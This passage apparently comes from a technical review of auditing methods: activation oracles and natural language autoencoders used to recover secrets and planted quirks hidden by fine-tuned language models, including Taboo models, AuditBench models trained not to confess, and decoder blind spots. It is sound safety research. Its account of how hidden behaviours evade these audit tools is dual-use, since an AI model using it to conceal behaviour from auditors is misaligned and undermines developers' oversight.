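| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Both frozen decoders beat the black-box agent on every model, but neither matched ADL on average. The AO's lead over the NLA comes mostly from a very strong result on the financial model. On the medical model, the AO barely beat the black-box agent and did worse than the NLA. Results from three fine-tunes of one base model aren't enough to show which kind of decoder is better.

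The NLA's shortfall may be partly due to how the agent used it. NLA descriptions tend to open with a label for the type of text, such as a blog-style article, and mention the topic only in passing. Because the label appeared in nearly every description and the topic in only some, the agent mistook the label for the main finding. An agent that knew about this pattern might have done better with the same descriptions.

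#### Most of the signal comes before the user's prompt

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the frozen NLAs activation differences from their 80 Taboo models (20 for each base model). They used 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a poem about rain in a desert town, and counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the secret word.

The best positions came before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the formatting tokens that surround it. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations there are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can therefore often recover the word without designing a clever prompt or having the target generate any tokens.

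Each of these positions gives only one vector per model, so it tends to work every time for a given model or not at all. If one position reveals nothing, the auditor should try several others. Positions inside the user's prompt had lower success rates, mostly below 30%, but failed completely on fewer models. The assistant's turn was the least informative.

That last finding seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who got their best Taboo results from the token that opens the assistant's turn. But their oracle read the target's full activation after a prompt that bluntly demanded the word. The target has to respond to that demand, so the word is plausibly active at that token, whereas a request for a poem doesn't involve the word. The best position probably depends on both the prompt and the type of input. The result for tokens before the user's prompt comes only from Taboo models.

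Descriptions that named the word usually came from different tokens than those that revealed the game by mentioning hints, secrets or guessing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the descriptions are too short for both, so the stronger concept displaces the weaker one. An auditor who reads only one position could learn that the target is hiding something but not what, or see the word without any sign that it is a secret.

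The Qwen NLA mentioned "book" for 40% of the differences from models whose secret was a different word, and it also mentioned "song" too often. Its high success rates on the models that do hide these words are therefore weak evidence that it detected the secret. The remedy is to run the same decoder on several other fine-tunes of the same base model and discount whatever appears for all of them.

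### Why Taboo scores from different papers don't compare

Taboo scores for frozen decoders range from 21% for Karvonen and colleagues to the 93% that Bersia and Gaintseva report for their base-trained oracle. This gap doesn't reflect decoder quality alone, because the set-ups also differ. The table shows how much they differ even among the three studies described above.

| Study | Target models | Prompts | What the decoder reads | What counts as a success |
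|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 20 words | Demands for the word | Activations from the whole prompt | The answer to a direct question is the word |
| *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* | Four base models, 3 words | Requests for the word | One activation at a time, at every position | The description at that position contains the word |
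| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | The same four base models, 20 words | Unrelated requests | One activation difference at a time | Any of four descriptions contains the word |

The results can't be compared directly, if only because their success criteria differ. An NLA that names the word at 20% of positions gives an auditor who reads the whole transcript many chances to see it, while an oracle that answers one question correctly 20% of the time gives only one chance per prompt. Allowing four attempts also raises the score. If each description had an independent 20% chance of naming the word, at least one of four would name it 59% of the time.

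The choice of words also affects the scores. "Ship" was the hardest of the three words on three of the four base models in the NLA experiment, and "book" can score well by accident. The Taboo models also come from different fine-tuning runs. Karvonen and colleagues used Cywiński and colleagues' original models, while Blasi Núñez and colleagues used later versions that Torrielli released for four other base models. A fair comparison of two decoders needs the same targets, prompts, positions and scoring for both.

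### How the target was fine-tuned

Even with all of those held constant, whether a decoder finds a behaviour can depend on how the behaviour was introduced into the target. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by introducing the same behaviours in different ways into two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion.

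They planted each quirk with up to seven recipes. Some trained a finished model on example conversations or on documents that mention the quirk indirectly. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. The most realistic recipe added the quirk to the data for OLMo's own DPO stage, so the model learned it during its ordinary training. The researchers adjusted the training until all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often, so that differences in readability could not come simply from a stronger quirk.

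The AO read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and a language model that hadn't been told the quirk tried to guess it from the AO's answers. It guessed correctly 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time for the models with the quirk built into the DPO stage.

Szablewski and colleagues also made "students" by training a clean model on conversations written by a model with the quirk. The students showed the quirk as often as their teachers, but the AO's success rate fell to 16.3%, and to about 6% when the teacher had learned the quirk through DPO after its normal training. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style that left a trace in the teacher, which the students didn't inherit because they learned from the teacher's ordinary writing.

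Mixing in unrelated data is the usual way to make such models more realistic, but it did not reliably make them harder to read. In eight comparisons on OLMo with equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the AO's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Including chat data in a Taboo model's training set therefore does not guarantee that the model will be a hard test.

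Access to the base model generally helped, but it also made the AO's success depend more on the recipe. For the Italian-food quirk, the AO's success was roughly the same on every version when it read ordinary activations, but varied greatly between versions when it read activation differences. These models had about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found a similar dependence in Llama-3.3-70B. Each of the benchmark's 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it good refusals or by a stronger method, KTO, that also penalized confessions.

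An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by chatting with it, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. One tool was an AO that described the target's activations on 50 generic prompts. White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

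Those averages cover five white-box tools, and the AO was one of the two best. Its most striking success was with a model biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 14 of 16 attempts with the AO, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. However, the best tools overall only prompted the target in varied ways, without using its internals.

A tool can make an agent perform worse by distracting it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents followed false leads from noisy tools and spent less time on questions that would have worked. Their AO tool needed several rounds of filtering before it was useful. A frozen decoder's descriptions are best treated as suggestions to test by questioning the target, and the audit should leave enough time for questions the decoder did not suggest.

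A poor result can also come from a damaged target model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of the small models made by Szablewski and colleagues. Two of them each repeated the false baking facts about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other got stuck repeating itself. Across the 19 models, the logit lens found the quirk more easily in those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues report this link for the logit lens, not for AOs, but a decoder trained on the base model could plausibly have the same trouble with a damaged copy.

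These studies have mixed implications for a real audit. A developer's fine-tuned model will usually work properly, which may make it easier to read than some test models. But its unwanted behaviour is more likely to have come from long and varied training than from a small set of examples, and the results on built-in quirks suggest that this makes the behaviour harder to find. The published success rates on Taboo are therefore probably optimistic for such a model.

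### The case for leaving the decoder alone

A frozen decoder needs no further training, so an auditor with 20 fine-tuned versions of the target model to check can start on all of them the same day.

Using one decoder for all the models also makes the results easier to interpret. If the same NLA outputs "moon" for one model and "ship" for another on identical text, the two models must differ, whereas with separate decoders the difference could come from the decoders. The comparison that showed "book" was a false alarm also requires the decoder to have the same tendencies each time.

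A frozen decoder was trained without any data from the target, so it can't have learned the answer in advance. It could still infer the answer from the surrounding text, but the auditor can check for this by decoding the base model's activations on the same text. A word that the decoder produces for the target, but not for the base model or other fine-tunes, is strong evidence about the target.

A frozen decoder has also learned only what the base model's activations normally look like, so anything fine-tuning added departs from that norm. If the decoder were trained on the target model instead, every example would contain the addition, and the decoder could learn to treat it as normal.

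An auditor can still improve the decoder without training it on the target model. When Karvonen and colleagues broadened the oracle's training data beyond questions about system prompts, ten of twelve combinations of model and test reached their best score with the full mixture. The gain on Taboo was large for Qwen3-8B. This broader training needs to be done only once and benefits every later audit of that base model's fine-tunes.

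A frozen decoder's negative results are hard to interpret. If its output shows nothing unusual, the target may have nothing unusual to find, or fine-tuning may have changed the activations in a way the decoder was never trained to describe. Testing more prompts and token positions can reduce this doubt but can't remove it, which is the main reason to consider training the decoder on the target's own activations.

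## Retraining the decoder briefly on new activations

An auditor who suspects that a frozen decoder is missing something can briefly continue training it on the target's activations. The decoder can already decode the base model's activations, so it only has to learn what fine-tuning changed. How much it can improve depends on the target. The old NLAs reconstructed the Gemma Taboo models' activations about as well as the base model's, so they have little room to improve. The Llama NLA has more room because it lost about 0.3 of FVE on prompts that asked for the secret.

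### The steps of a short run

The procedure is simplest when the Activation Oracle and the target are both made with LoRA. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, they then share all their weights except their adapters, so one copy of the shared weights in memory is enough for both.

In each training step, the software switches on the target's adapter, runs a text and records the activations. It then switches to the oracle's adapter and injects the activations next to a question. It compares the oracle's answer with the stored label and adjusts the oracle's adapter. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations with the adapter off, so retraining changes only the recording pass. The target's adapter has to be off while the oracle answers, because otherwise the fine-tuned weights would become part of the decoder.

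If the developer changed all of the target's weights, the auditor has to keep a second model in memory or record the activations beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations during training to avoid storing them for a million examples, but the activations for a short run take up little space. An activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Their nearby-text exercises average about 13 activations each, so 50,000 exercises would take roughly 5 gigabytes.

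#### Choosing texts and positions

Karvonen and colleagues took half the texts for these exercises from web pages and half from real chatbot conversations. Such texts are a sensible default because nobody selected them with the target's secret in mind. But fine-tuning barely changes the activations on neutral text, so these texts expose the decoder to only a small part of the change. Adding texts on a suspected topic would expose it to more, but could also put the answer into the training labels.

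Text that the model wrote itself may work slightly better. When Bauer and colleagues replaced web pages with the model's own chains of reasoning, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274. But a Taboo model's own text would contain hints about its secret, so an auditor should be careful here. Bauer and colleagues also suspect their texts contained too much mathematics, which is a reason to include many topics.

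The run should also take activations from varied token positions. When Karvonen and colleagues always took the activation from the same position in a text, their oracles generalized poorly, so they chose a random position among the last few tokens.

#### Choosing labels

The simplest labels are the words just before or after the recorded tokens. The auditor can also reuse the old questions and answers if they are about the text rather than the model's behaviour. An NLA needs no labels, so the auditor can continue its original training on the target's activations.

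Training an oracle on a mixture of questions and nearby text works better than training it on questions alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained two versions on 400,000 examples each, one using only questions and the other using nearby text for 60% of its examples. The second did better on most tests, although its training included far fewer questions.

None of these labels describes what the target learned in fine-tuning, so an oracle can answer every training question without using anything that fine-tuning added. Bersia and Gaintseva found that a full training run of this kind can even leave the oracle unable to detect the target's secret.

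### Half an hour on one chip

Training on 5% of the data in Karvonen and colleagues' full recipe would use 50,000 examples, or 3.25 million tokens. If training time scales linearly with data, this would take half an H100 hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 10 H100 hours for the full run. With their batch size of 16, the oracle's adapter would receive 3,125 updates.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, 5% of a full decoder training run would take an estimated 4.5 H200 hours. An auditor with 20 fine-tuned versions of the model would need 90 hours to adapt a decoder to each, compared with 1,800 hours for full runs. The estimate assumes that training time grows linearly with the number of examples, which is reasonable because each example takes about the same amount of computation. It leaves out loading the models and testing the decoder, which could take more than half an hour.

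If the auditor keeps the original proportions, the 50,000 examples would consist of:

- 30,000 exercises on nearby text
- 16,800 yes/no questions
- 3,200 questions about system prompts

The 5% figure is a starting point that hasn't been shown to be optimal. No one appears to have published how audit accuracy changes with the amount of data from the target. The nearest evidence comes from decoders trained from scratch on models that were not under audit. Karvonen and colleagues got better results from a million examples than from 400,000, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports that answers improved as the training set grew from 200,000 to 951,000 questions. A decoder that only has to adjust to slightly changed activations may need far fewer examples, but these results don't show how many.

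### How early the gains come

Bauer and colleagues offer some support for a short run. Most of the improvement on their tests came within the first 10% of training, which they put at about 200,000 tokens. That figure doesn't match their main runs, which lasted 50 million tokens, so 10% would be 5 million. The smaller figure may come from shorter exploratory runs, or it may be a mistake.

The difference affects the budget, so the table converts each amount into examples and chip time, using the 65 tokens per example and the training speeds from Karvonen and colleagues.

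| Amount of training | Tokens | Examples | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated 200,000 tokens | 0.2 million | about 3,000 | 2 H100 minutes | 17 H200 minutes |
| 5% of the full recipe | 3.25 million | 50,000 | 30 H100 minutes | 4.5 H200 hours |
| A tenth of 50 million tokens | 5 million | about 77,000 | 46 H100 minutes | 7 H200 hours |
| Full recipe | 65 million | 1 million | 10 H100 hours | 90 H200 hours |

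The larger number is safer to plan with because it follows from the run length that the paper states repeatedly. An auditor can still save a checkpoint after 3,000 examples with almost no extra effort and check whether anything has improved.

Either way, the finding may not carry over to retraining. Bauer and colleagues were training new oracles, which had to learn to read injected activations from scratch, and much of the early gain probably came from that. A base-trained decoder has already learned to do this. Bauer and colleagues also meant their advice for researchers who want to find out quickly whether a new kind of training data helps, and they expected their scores to rise with further training. They list training directly on the activations of fine-tuned models as an idea for future work.

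#### When to stop

The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Bauer and colleagues warn that it keeps falling on nearby-text exercises even when the oracle gets no better at anything useful. The auditor should instead test each checkpoint on questions held out of training, using activations from both the target and the base model. The most relevant test uses other fine-tuned versions of the same base model whose secrets are known. It makes sense to stop when the decoder no longer gets better at finding those secrets or starts to get worse at reading the base model.

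Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions, whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher probability when the true answer was yes. Scored by how well those probabilities separated the true yes cases from the true no cases, it reached 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is better to track than accuracy, because retraining could change how often the oracle says "No", and so its accuracy, without changing what it can read from the activations.

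The learning rate schedule also has to fit the short run. Karvonen and colleagues raise the learning rate during the first tenth of training and then lower it steadily to zero. An auditor who plans to train on 50,000 examples should fit the whole schedule into them, because stopping a longer schedule after 5% would end the run while the learning rate was still rising.

### Mixing in old data

A decoder retrained only on new data can forget what it learned earlier. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle on one type of task at a time and found that it forgot the tasks missing from the current stage. They recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks.

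An experiment in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows the size of the effect. The researchers had a decoder that could classify and summarize texts from their activations, and they wanted it to retrieve facts too. They scored its answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Training | Classification and summaries | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and summaries only | 0.314 | 0.143 |
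| The same, followed by facts only | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| All tasks together | 0.314 | 0.361 |

The decoder's score fell by more than a third when it was trained on facts alone. Training on everything together avoided this loss, and the decoder learned the facts almost as well.

Both results are about forgetting tasks, but an auditor who moves from the base model to the target changes the source of the activations, so the decoder could also forget how to read the base model's activations. Including some of those activations among the old examples is a reasonable guard against both kinds of forgetting. The decoder then stays usable on the base model, where the auditor needs it to check whether a suspicious word also appears.

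Varied data also makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles at six learning rates. With the full data mixture, the results barely changed except at the highest rate. Oracles trained only on questions about system prompts identified the user's gender 91% of the time at the best learning rate but 65% at the second best. An auditor who trains on a small, uniform dataset may therefore get a worse decoder just because of an unlucky choice of learning rate.

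Narrow training also may not help much. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific tasks about a model's reasoning, and the oracles matched linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) but never clearly beat them. If an auditor has a single yes/no question and labelled examples for it, a probe will probably do as well and takes far less compute.

### Training on other models' secrets

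Labels for a decoder that reads activation differences have to describe what fine-tuning changed. Labels about nearby text don't suit it, because the subtraction removes most of what the text contributed. The auditor doesn't know what fine-tuning changed in the target, but this is known for model organisms. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore continued training two NLAs on differences from Taboo models whose secrets they knew, and tested the NLAs on Taboo models that were not in the training data.

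They divided the 20 secret words into three groups:

- six for training: book, clock, dance, moon, ship and song
- seven for choosing settings and the best checkpoint: chair, gold, green, rock, salt, smile and wave
- seven for the final test: blue, cloud, flag, flame, jump, leaf and snow

They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the experiment with one configuration on Gemma-3-12B.

#### The training data

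The researchers gave each training model 140 prompts that demanded the secret word. For Qwen, they recorded the activation difference a quarter of the way and halfway through the prompt, which gave 1,680 examples across six models. For Gemma, they recorded it only at the word "a" in the system prompt, which gave 840.

Training used positions where the untrained NLA sometimes named the word and sometimes didn't, because the method learns from that contrast. The verbalizer writes eight descriptions of each difference, and if all eight name the word, or none does, the method learns nothing from them about naming the word.

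The researchers took the other 70% of the data from their word-analogy experiment to keep the NLA from forgetting how to describe combined vectors. The full training sets had 5,600 examples for Qwen and 2,800 for Gemma. Both are small, but one pass through the Qwen set requires the verbalizer to write 44,800 descriptions.

#### The reward

Each description earned a reward with two parts:

reward = −2(1 − cos(z, R(v))) + α · m

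Here z is the activation difference, v is the description, and R(v) is the vector the reconstructor produces from v. The first part is the usual NLA reward for good reconstruction. In the second part, m is 1 if the description contains the right word and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of this bonus.

With α = 1, naming the word is worth as much as raising the cosine similarity by 0.5. For example, a description that names the word and has a similarity of 0.6 scores −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, while one that omits the word and has a similarity of 0.8 scores −0.4.

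The size of the bonus mattered a great deal. With α = 0.5, the Qwen NLA soon mentioned hints, secrets or guessing in nearly every description, whatever the input, and it showed little lasting improvement at naming the word. With α = 2, its success rose quickly, then fell back to the starting level for most of the first two passes through the data. All three settings used the same kind of data, so seeing other fine-tunes' activations is evidently not enough by itself.

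The researchers also tried a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong secret word in a description. Success within the user's prompt rose to about 45% in the first 100 steps, then fell to roughly the level reached without the penalty.

#### Results on unseen models

For the test, the NLA generated one description per difference, at every token position. The table shows the results for the best checkpoints with α = 1.

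| Result on the seven test models | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that name the secret, before training | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Descriptions that name the secret, after training | 35.8% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss at any position, secret word | none | 11.9 points |
| Average change, words about the game | −9.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Average change, analogies | +6.1 points | +5.7 points |

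The Qwen NLA became almost four times as likely to name the secret. Training gave no bonus for naming the test words, so it could not simply have memorized them. It also rarely named the wrong test word, mostly in under 2% of descriptions, except for "snow", which it began to mention for several other models in up to 12.6% of descriptions. This may account for some of its success on the model whose secret is "snow".

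Five of the seven test models improved substantially, but the NLA still rarely recovered "flag" and "flame". Training used only two positions, but the gains spread to the rest of the user's prompt and to most tokens of the assistant's turn. On the models used to choose settings, the NLA still never named the word at positions where it had never done so before training. This training seems to strengthen a signal that the decoder already occasionally picks up, so it may not help an auditor whose frozen decoder finds nothing.

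The Qwen NLA's success also had a drawback, because its descriptions mentioned the game less. At one position, words such as "hint" and "secret" became 56.4 points less common. An auditor might therefore see "cloud" in a description with no sign that the model is hiding the word.

Gemma's data may largely explain its weaker result. The word "a" comes before the user's request, so its activation is the same for all 140 prompts. The 840 Taboo examples therefore contained only six different vectors, one for each training model. Qwen's positions lay inside the prompts, where the activations vary. Gemma's success on the models used for choosing settings peaked between the first and second pass through the data and then declined, which supports stopping early. But the researchers tried only one configuration on Gemma, so Gemma itself may also be harder to adapt.

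#### What the decoder learned

This approach adapts a decoder to fine-tuned models in general rather than to one target. As with a frozen decoder, the training data includes no activations or labels from the model being audited. A company could train the decoder once on its own model organisms, then use it in every later audit of models fine-tuned from the same base.

The evidence for such general use is still limited, because all the training and test models played the same game. The prompts in both training and testing were demands for the secret word, and the NLA learned from the bonus that there is a word to find. A model trained to give bad medical advice has no single secret word, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues leave open whether their trained NLA would do better on such a model. Training on organisms with many different hidden behaviours would be a natural next experiment.

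The reward would then be harder to design, because a computer can check exactly whether a description contains "moon" but not whether it captures a subtle change in behaviour. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge of their oracle's answers. Some test scores rose and others fell, and the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

Training an oracle on fine-tuned models' activations also doesn't help if the labels are ordinary. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles with standard questions on one Taboo model, and these were generally worse than the base-trained oracle at naming another Taboo model's secret word. The reward for naming the secret was probably essential to the Qwen result.

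### Retraining only the input adapter

An auditor can keep the decoder as it is and retrain only the module that converts activations into its input. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* calls this module an adapter, but it doesn't change a language model's weights as a LoRA adapter does. The module turns one activation into 64 vectors, which the decoder receives in place of ordinary input tokens.

The researchers first train this input adapter alone by having the unchanged decoder reproduce the original text from the adapter's output. They then train the input adapter together with a LoRA adapter on the decoder, using about 950,000 questions and answers. To move to a new target model, they freeze the decoder and its LoRA adapter and train a new input adapter from scratch.

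They tested this approach between two different model families, with Qwen3-4B as the decoder throughout. The table compares this approach with training both parts for the new target. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer.

| Model whose activations the decoder reads | What the researchers trained for it | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Input adapter and decoder | 0.254 | 0.344 |
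| Qwen3-4B | Input adapter only, decoder from Llama | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Input adapter and decoder | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Input adapter only, decoder from Qwen | 0.257 | 0.346 |

Training only the input adapter worked as well as full training in one direction and slightly worse in the other. A fine-tuned copy should be easier to adapt to than a different model family, because its activations are already close to those the decoder knows. The auditor could also start from the old input adapter rather than from scratch. The researchers did not test a fine-tuned copy or reuse of the old adapter.

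Another experiment helps explain why this works. Without the input adapter's output, the trained decoder still did fairly well at classification, where it could rely on typical answers, but it did much worse on facts and summaries, which require information from the particular activation. The decoder's own training seems mostly to teach it how to answer, which should not need to change when the target model does.

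Leaving the decoder unchanged may give an auditor less to retest, because the decoder's tendencies to report or omit things stay the same. But the input adapter could still learn to filter out whatever is present in all the target's activations, so the decoder could miss it.

The method also takes more training than its name suggests. The input adapter has 241 million parameters, compared with 132 million in the decoder's LoRA adapter, and the researchers trained it for up to ten passes through the data. Each layer of each target model needs its own input adapter. A fine-tuned copy might need only a single matrix that maps its activations back towards the base model's, similar to the one in the tuned lens. For activations of 4,096 numbers, this matrix would have 16.8 million parameters.

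The larger savings come from storing the activations in advance, so the target model doesn't have to be in memory during training. Reading a 12-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter decoder took 11.6 GPU-hours per pass in the question-answering stage, compared with 26.5 when the larger model served as its own decoder. The smaller decoder's loss on held-out data was only slightly higher, at 1.66 compared with 1.60.

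These results are little evidence of whether the decoder can find secrets, because all the questions were about text the model had just read. Even on these questions, the decoder often got details wrong. Two language models graded 50 of its answers about facts. They rated 64% to 70% at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details. A hidden word or a narrow bias is such a detail, so an auditor would need to test the new input adapter on models with known secrets before relying on it.

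## Why a decoder trained on the target can fail to report what it hides

Bersia and Gaintseva found in July 2026 that training an Activation Oracle on a target's own activations can make it worse at finding what that target hides, even though such training ought to make it the best decoder for that target. An oracle trained on a model that hid the word "moon" was worse at finding "moon" than an oracle trained on the base model. It was also worse than an oracle trained on a model that hid a different word, so the training had specifically impaired its ability to detect the word its own target hid.

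### Five words and three kinds of oracle

All the targets were Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B, with the secret words "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave". The cooperative models gave helpful clues without saying the word. The strict models also learned to refuse attempts to extract it, and their training data included ordinary requests so they wouldn't refuse everything. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each type once on Taboo data alone and once on an equal mixture of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

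Cooperative models trained only on Taboo data said the secret word in at most 2.3% of their replies, and the strict models refused more than 90% of extraction attempts.

The oracles read the activations of the target's reply in five settings, each with 100 prompts:

- **Hint:** the user asks for a clue.
- **Extraction:** the user tries to force the word out, for example with a fake debugging command.
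- **Thinking:** the user tells the target to picture the word but not reveal it.
- **Same text:** the user asks for a hint, but the researchers replace the reply with a fixed neutral sentence such as "I understand."
- **Off-topic:** the user asks for a sum or a simple fact.

In the hint setting, the reply contains clues, so an oracle can succeed by text inversion. This doesn't work in the same-text setting, because the words are identical for every target.

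For each target, the researchers compared three kinds of oracle. They trained the base oracle on the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the same-secret oracle on a Taboo model with the target's own word, and the other-secret oracles on Taboo models with different words. They used the same training questions and answers for all of them. In the test, each oracle had to name the secret word, and an answer counted as exact if it contained the word.

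### What the oracles recovered

The blind spot was largest for the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data. The table gives exact recovery for these models, averaged over the five words.

| Setting | Base oracle | Other-secret oracles | Same-secret oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Thinking | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Extraction | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Same text | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
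| Off-topic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the hint setting, training on any Taboo model lowered the oracle's score by 23 percentage points. Training on a model with the same word lowered it by another 36 points, and only this additional drop is specific to the concept.

Training noise is an unlikely explanation, even though each oracle was trained only once. For all five words, the same-secret oracle did worse on hints than each of the four other-secret oracles. If the order were random, this would happen about once in 3,000 experiments.

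The same-text results are more worrying than the headline figures. With no clues in the reply, the base oracle found the word 68% of the time, but the other-secret oracles almost never did, so much of their success in the hint setting may have come from reading the clues. Even the base oracle found nothing on off-topic prompts, so that setting can't reveal a blind spot.

The differences were much smaller for the other Taboo models. The next table compares all four types in the hint setting.

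| Target model | Base oracle | Other-secret oracles | Same-secret oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, half ordinary chat | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, Taboo data only | 44% | 39% | 37% |
| Strict, half ordinary chat (book, flag and wave only) | 48% | 47% | 44% |

For the strict models trained on Taboo data alone, the gap between same-secret and other-secret oracles is only two points and isn't consistent. The two did equally well on "book", and the same-secret oracle did better on "wave". These models are hard for every oracle, and no oracle recovered the word when the model refused an extraction attempt.

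Mixing ordinary chat into the target's training data shrank the gap for cooperative models from 36 points to 7, but only where the reply contained clues. In the same-text setting, the base oracle named the secret word of models trained on this mix 84% of the time, compared with 33% for the other-secret oracles and 15% for the same-secret oracle. A developer's model will usually have had plenty of ordinary training data, but these figures suggest that such data alone doesn't make retraining the oracle safe.

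### Two secrets in one model

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a cooperative model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", using 2,400 conversations for each word. They then had every oracle read the same activations and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words. The table shows the averages in the hint setting.

| Oracle trained on | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
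| Base model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Each word got its lowest probability from the oracle that had trained on it. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" less than a fifth of the probability that the base oracle did, and the "moon" oracle gave "moon" less than half. The same pattern appeared in the extraction and thinking settings. It was weaker for oracles trained on the mixed-data models.

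The paper overstates one part of this result when it says the "moon" oracle rated "moon" below "leaf". In its own figures, "moon" is twice as probable as "leaf". All the oracles did poorly at reading "leaf" in this model, so the fair comparison is between oracles on the same word. On that comparison, the blind spot depends on the oracle's training, not on which model it is reading.

### What happens inside the oracle

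An oracle could miss the word because the information never gets into it, or because the information gets in but doesn't affect the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva use three measurements to argue for the second explanation.

#### Probes can still tell the secrets apart

The researchers recorded each oracle's own internal activations while it wrote its answer and averaged them over the answer's tokens. They then trained a linear probe to predict from this average which of the five words the target was hiding. At layer 33 of 36, the probe was right about 94% of the time for the base oracle and 93% for the oracles trained on Taboo models, compared with 20% for random guessing.

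This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average includes the tokens of the answer. If an oracle regularly answers "tree" for the model that hides "leaf", the probe can learn to map "tree" to "leaf".

The probe may also be identifying the target model rather than its secret word. A similar probe on the targets' own activations identified the right model over 98% of the time on off-topic prompts, where the base oracle never found the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that this other probe may be detecting a stable signature of each fine-tuned model. The probes do show that some information distinguishing the targets reaches the oracle, but it is less clear whether the oracle represents the word "leaf" itself.

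#### The word drops in rank in the later layers

The second measurement applies the logit lens to the oracle, ranking all 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary at each layer. The researchers compared the secret word's rank in a same-secret oracle with its rank in the base oracle:

degradation = log₁₀(rank in same-secret oracle / rank in base oracle)

A value of 0 means no difference, and a value of 1 means the rank is ten times worse. The degradation was small in the early layers, became noticeable around the middle of the network and grew sharply towards the end. At layer 33, when reading the cooperative "leaf" model, the base oracle had a median rank of 3 for "leaf", while the oracle trained on that model had a median rank of 8,788. The trained oracle ranked "moon" at 29 when it read the "moon" model. The logit lens generally works poorly in early layers, so the small difference there doesn't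 prove that the two oracles process the word alike.

The word's rank in the final answer was much less extreme. In the hint setting, the same-secret oracle ranked a median of 1 token above the right one for "book", "flag" and "moon", 6 for "wave" and 23 for "leaf". An auditor who checked the oracle's second choice would therefore often have found the word. This would not have worked in the same-text setting, where the medians ranged from 175 to 2,571.

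#### Removing part of the adapter brings the word back

Only the third measurement intervenes on the oracle. The researchers switched off the oracle's LoRA adapter in six layers at a time and measured how probable the secret word became. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 gave the strongest and most consistent recovery. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those of the intact oracle and the base oracle in the hint setting. The comparison is rough because the base figures come from about 300 replies per word and the others from only 20.

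| Secret word | Intact same-secret oracle | Adapter off in layers 18–23 | Base oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

"Flag" and "moon" returned almost to the base oracle's level, while the other three recovered only partly. Switching off layers 12 to 17 also helped for every word. Switching off the first six layers reduced the probability to nearly zero, presumably because the oracle needs them to read activations or to answer at all.

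This shows that what the oracle learned in its middle layers lowers the probability of the right answer. But the researchers ran the test only on each oracle's own word. Without the same test on other words, or on the base oracle, we can't tell whether the recovery is specific to the blind spot. What the oracle learned in those layers might make correct guesses of every kind less likely.

### Why the oracle's confidence is no warning

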